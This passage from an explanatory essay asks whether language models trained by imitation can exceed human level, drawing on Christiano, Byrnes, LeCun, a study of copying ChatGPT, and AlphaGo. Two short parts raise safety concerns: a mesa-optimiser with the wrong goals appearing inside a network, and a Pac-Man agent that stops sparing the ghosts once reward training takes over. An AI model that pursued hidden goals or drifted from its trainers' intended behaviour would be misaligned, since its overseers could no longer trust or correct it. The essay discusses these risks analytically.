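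Christiano distinguished two extremes, with most real cases between them. At one, the network optimises only because it is imitating people who do, and at the other, an optimiser produces the imitation. Suppose a model writes an engineer's comparison of five bridge designs and picks a good one. At the first extreme, the search takes place in the written comparison, because that is how engineers work. At the second, something inside the network is searching for the best prediction, even when the model is imitating small talk.

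Christiano thought the optimising done by the language models of the time clearly came from imitation. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them text they could predict only by solving it. He took each stronger system that still fit this pattern as weak evidence that any change would come later than one might have thought. He said the question for safety is whether a mesa-optimiser with the wrong goals appears before or after superhuman behaviour. He suggested 50% as a more reasonable starting point than Yudkowsky's confidence.

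The experiment with fictional film facts fits Christiano's pattern, because the model did much better when it wrote down the intermediate name. But writing out steps gives any network more computation, so it could help an internal optimiser too. A fairer test would compare human-style written steps with the same number of meaningless tokens, though the written steps would still have the advantage of storing intermediate results.

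Researchers could also disable the components that a model needs for planning and measure its loss on text that involves no planning. If the loss rose sharply, the model would probably be using the same components to imitate text in general. Both tests need base models, because reinforcement learning could create an optimiser that imitation learning did not.

An idealised reasoner doesn't fit neatly at either extreme. It would help produce the imitation, but it wouldn't need to search for anything or have a goal.

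### Three possible ceilings

The claim that imitation can't take a system beyond human level could refer to any of three ceilings:

- **The average author.** Imitators can pass this one by removing noise, as Goldberg's equations did with clinical psychologists.
- **The best author in each field.** A model that answers each question as the right specialist would can reach this ceiling but not pass it.
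- **What all the authors together could infer.** Ana's and Ben's café bills jointly imply the price of a coffee, which neither of them knows. The model that combined fictional film facts passed the best-author ceiling in this way, though only on some questions.

The last ceiling could be very high. A system that reached it could prove every theorem that follows from published mathematics, even those whose proofs would take centuries to find. It still couldn't know facts that no text implies, such as the result of an experiment that depends on an unknown property of a new material. The arguments against imitation learning concern different ceilings, so an argument that is right about one may have little bearing on the others.

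### A snapshot of someone who is still learning

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation captures a snapshot of a person but not how that person learns over months. Suppose Joe spends a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating Joe as he is before or after that month. He doesn't think they can imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a new field.

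Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems don't have it by default, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, so a model taught something in one conversation won't remember it in the next.

Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a program that learns to play the video game Breakout over a million steps, changing its own weights as it improves. Another network learns to imitate the program's moves, including the early bad ones, and then researchers freeze the imitator's weights. To keep improving as the program did, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes in its activations alone. A hypothetical computer with unlimited power could find the original learning algorithm by considering every possible program, but a real network can represent only calculations that fit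 within its layers.

A commenter replied that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which a model trains on text with all linear algebra removed, then receives linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. He argues that understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, and the network has a limited number of layers in which to work through such a chain of ideas. It starts again from the same weights at every token, so he thinks its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks.

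The commenter thinks a good enough model could put an insight from its later layers into words that its early layers could quickly use at the next token. Reinforcement learning might train it to write explanations suited to itself. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement remains open. Models trained on pre-1931 text managed to write very simple Python programs. That is about what Byrnes would expect, although those models were weak in general.

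Byrnes's argument doesn't set a limit on how good a frozen model can be. Such a model could still be better than the average author, or combine the knowledge of the best ones. The argument applies mainly to the most capable reasoner, one that works out what all human text implies, because that might require years of forming new concepts and building on them. Byrnes says the argument doesn't rule out language models scaling to superintelligence.

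Another way to get continual learning is to keep changing the model's weights after training. A commenter on Byrnes's post cites a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network turns new material directly into changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes doubts that this method counts as the open-ended learning he has in mind.

Even if such a method worked, it could undermine the case for imitation as a safety measure. Suppose a program learns to play Pac-Man from people who spare the ghosts, and then trains further to raise its score. It will probably soon stop sparing them, because the new training rewards points rather than playing like people.

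### Finished text and the work behind it

*Process vs. Product* argues that language models are trained on finished work, such as books, working programs and Sherlock Holmes stories, but not on the drafting, editing, debugging and plotting that produced it. Schools teach long multiplication by having pupils practise the procedure, but GPT-4, which had learned mostly from finished text, got 3,523 × 5,573 wrong in all ten attempts.

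If this is right, a model might do worse than even the average author on tasks that need planning and revision. But some text does show the process. Textbooks explain long multiplication step by step, and people post failed attempts at problems on forums. The essay also describes a Google tool that learned from the sequence of edits programmers made. Starting with an empty file, it wrote a basic working program and then added features one at a time, as a programmer might. It still couldn't learn from what the programmers were thinking between edits.

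Yudkowsky points out that predicting text can be harder than writing it, which is another reason imitation learning might not keep a system at human level. To predict the last page of a detective story, it helps to work out how the author constructed the plot. But a network won't necessarily learn to do this just because it would improve its predictions.

The essay was sceptical that language models would soon be able to talk themselves through complex tasks. That scepticism now looks too strong, at least for mathematics, because models that write long chains of reasoning solve very hard problems. But reinforcement learning helped to train those models, so their success doesn't show that imitating finished text was enough.

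### Errors in long outputs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens about 0.7% of the time. Even a small error rate would therefore make long answers almost always wrong.

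This estimate depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose half of the model's answers have no risk of error and the other half have a risk of 0.2% per token. The average rate is still 0.1%, but about 50% of the 5,000-token answers are now correct, because all the errors fall in the other half. Errors could cluster like this if a model understands some problems well and others badly.

The formula also assumes that the model can't recover from an error. If it notices and corrects 95% of its errors, the effective rate falls to 0.005% per token, and about 78% of the 5,000-token answers are correct. Finished text gives a model few examples of such corrections because authors and editors have usually removed the mistakes. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger when combined with the complaint about process.

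LeCun's calculation concerns the length of the task and doesn't imply a ceiling at any particular author's level. A person who could never go back and correct anything would face the same problem. A model could beat the best author on short questions and still do worse than the average author on a long project.

### Copying a stronger model

An imitator can also fall short of its source. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each one. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better.

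Tests with right answers, however, showed that broad training on ChatGPT's responses closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that those responses didn't cover well. Accuracy on questions about facts from Wikipedia even fell. In one case, the imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but explained a machine-learning method incorrectly. The crowd workers may have missed such errors because they lacked the expertise or time to check.

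Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the main limitation was the base models' ability. This is some evidence that these base models did not contain an excellent reasoner that better examples could easily bring out. If they had contained one, training on ChatGPT's answers should have improved many tasks at once. But the models were small, and the hypothesis is about the limit of very large ones.

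Narrow training worked better, and about 6,000 synthetic examples resembling the questions about Wikipedia facts sharply raised accuracy on those questions. The training may have taught the model to retrieve facts it had already stored, or added some new ones. Either way, it didn't produce the broad improvement that the hypothesis predicts from a small amount of training.

Imitation worked better for the model that Yue and colleagues tested, which gained ability from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, possibly because that text showed the steps behind an answer, while the ChatGPT data mostly showed finished replies. The tests also differed, so the comparison can't establish the reason. In both cases the training text came from another model, and neither result shows an imitator outperforming the best human author.

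### Learning from experience

Reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for systems that learn mainly from experience, by acting and observing what happens. The Go program AlphaGo is an example of what this can add to imitation. According to *Process vs. Product*, one of its networks first learned from 30 million moves by human experts, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from no human games and eventually beat the original.

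AlphaGo shows that learning from experience can take a system past the best human players, since the moves it discovered didn't have to appear in any game record. It doesn't show how strong a much larger imitator might have become. The rules of Go determine the best moves, so people who knew the rules could in principle have inferred them. Experience helped AlphaGo find moves that people had not worked out, but it didn't need to supply new information about the world.

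Through experience, a system can learn things about the world that all existing text together doesn't imply, for example by running an experiment on a new material. Text does record people's experience, including the results of millions of experiments, and the models tested on BrainBench made good use of such records. But they could only extrapolate from experiments that people had already done.

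Learning from experience also needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can determine who won a game of Go, but it's much less clear how to judge a million novels.
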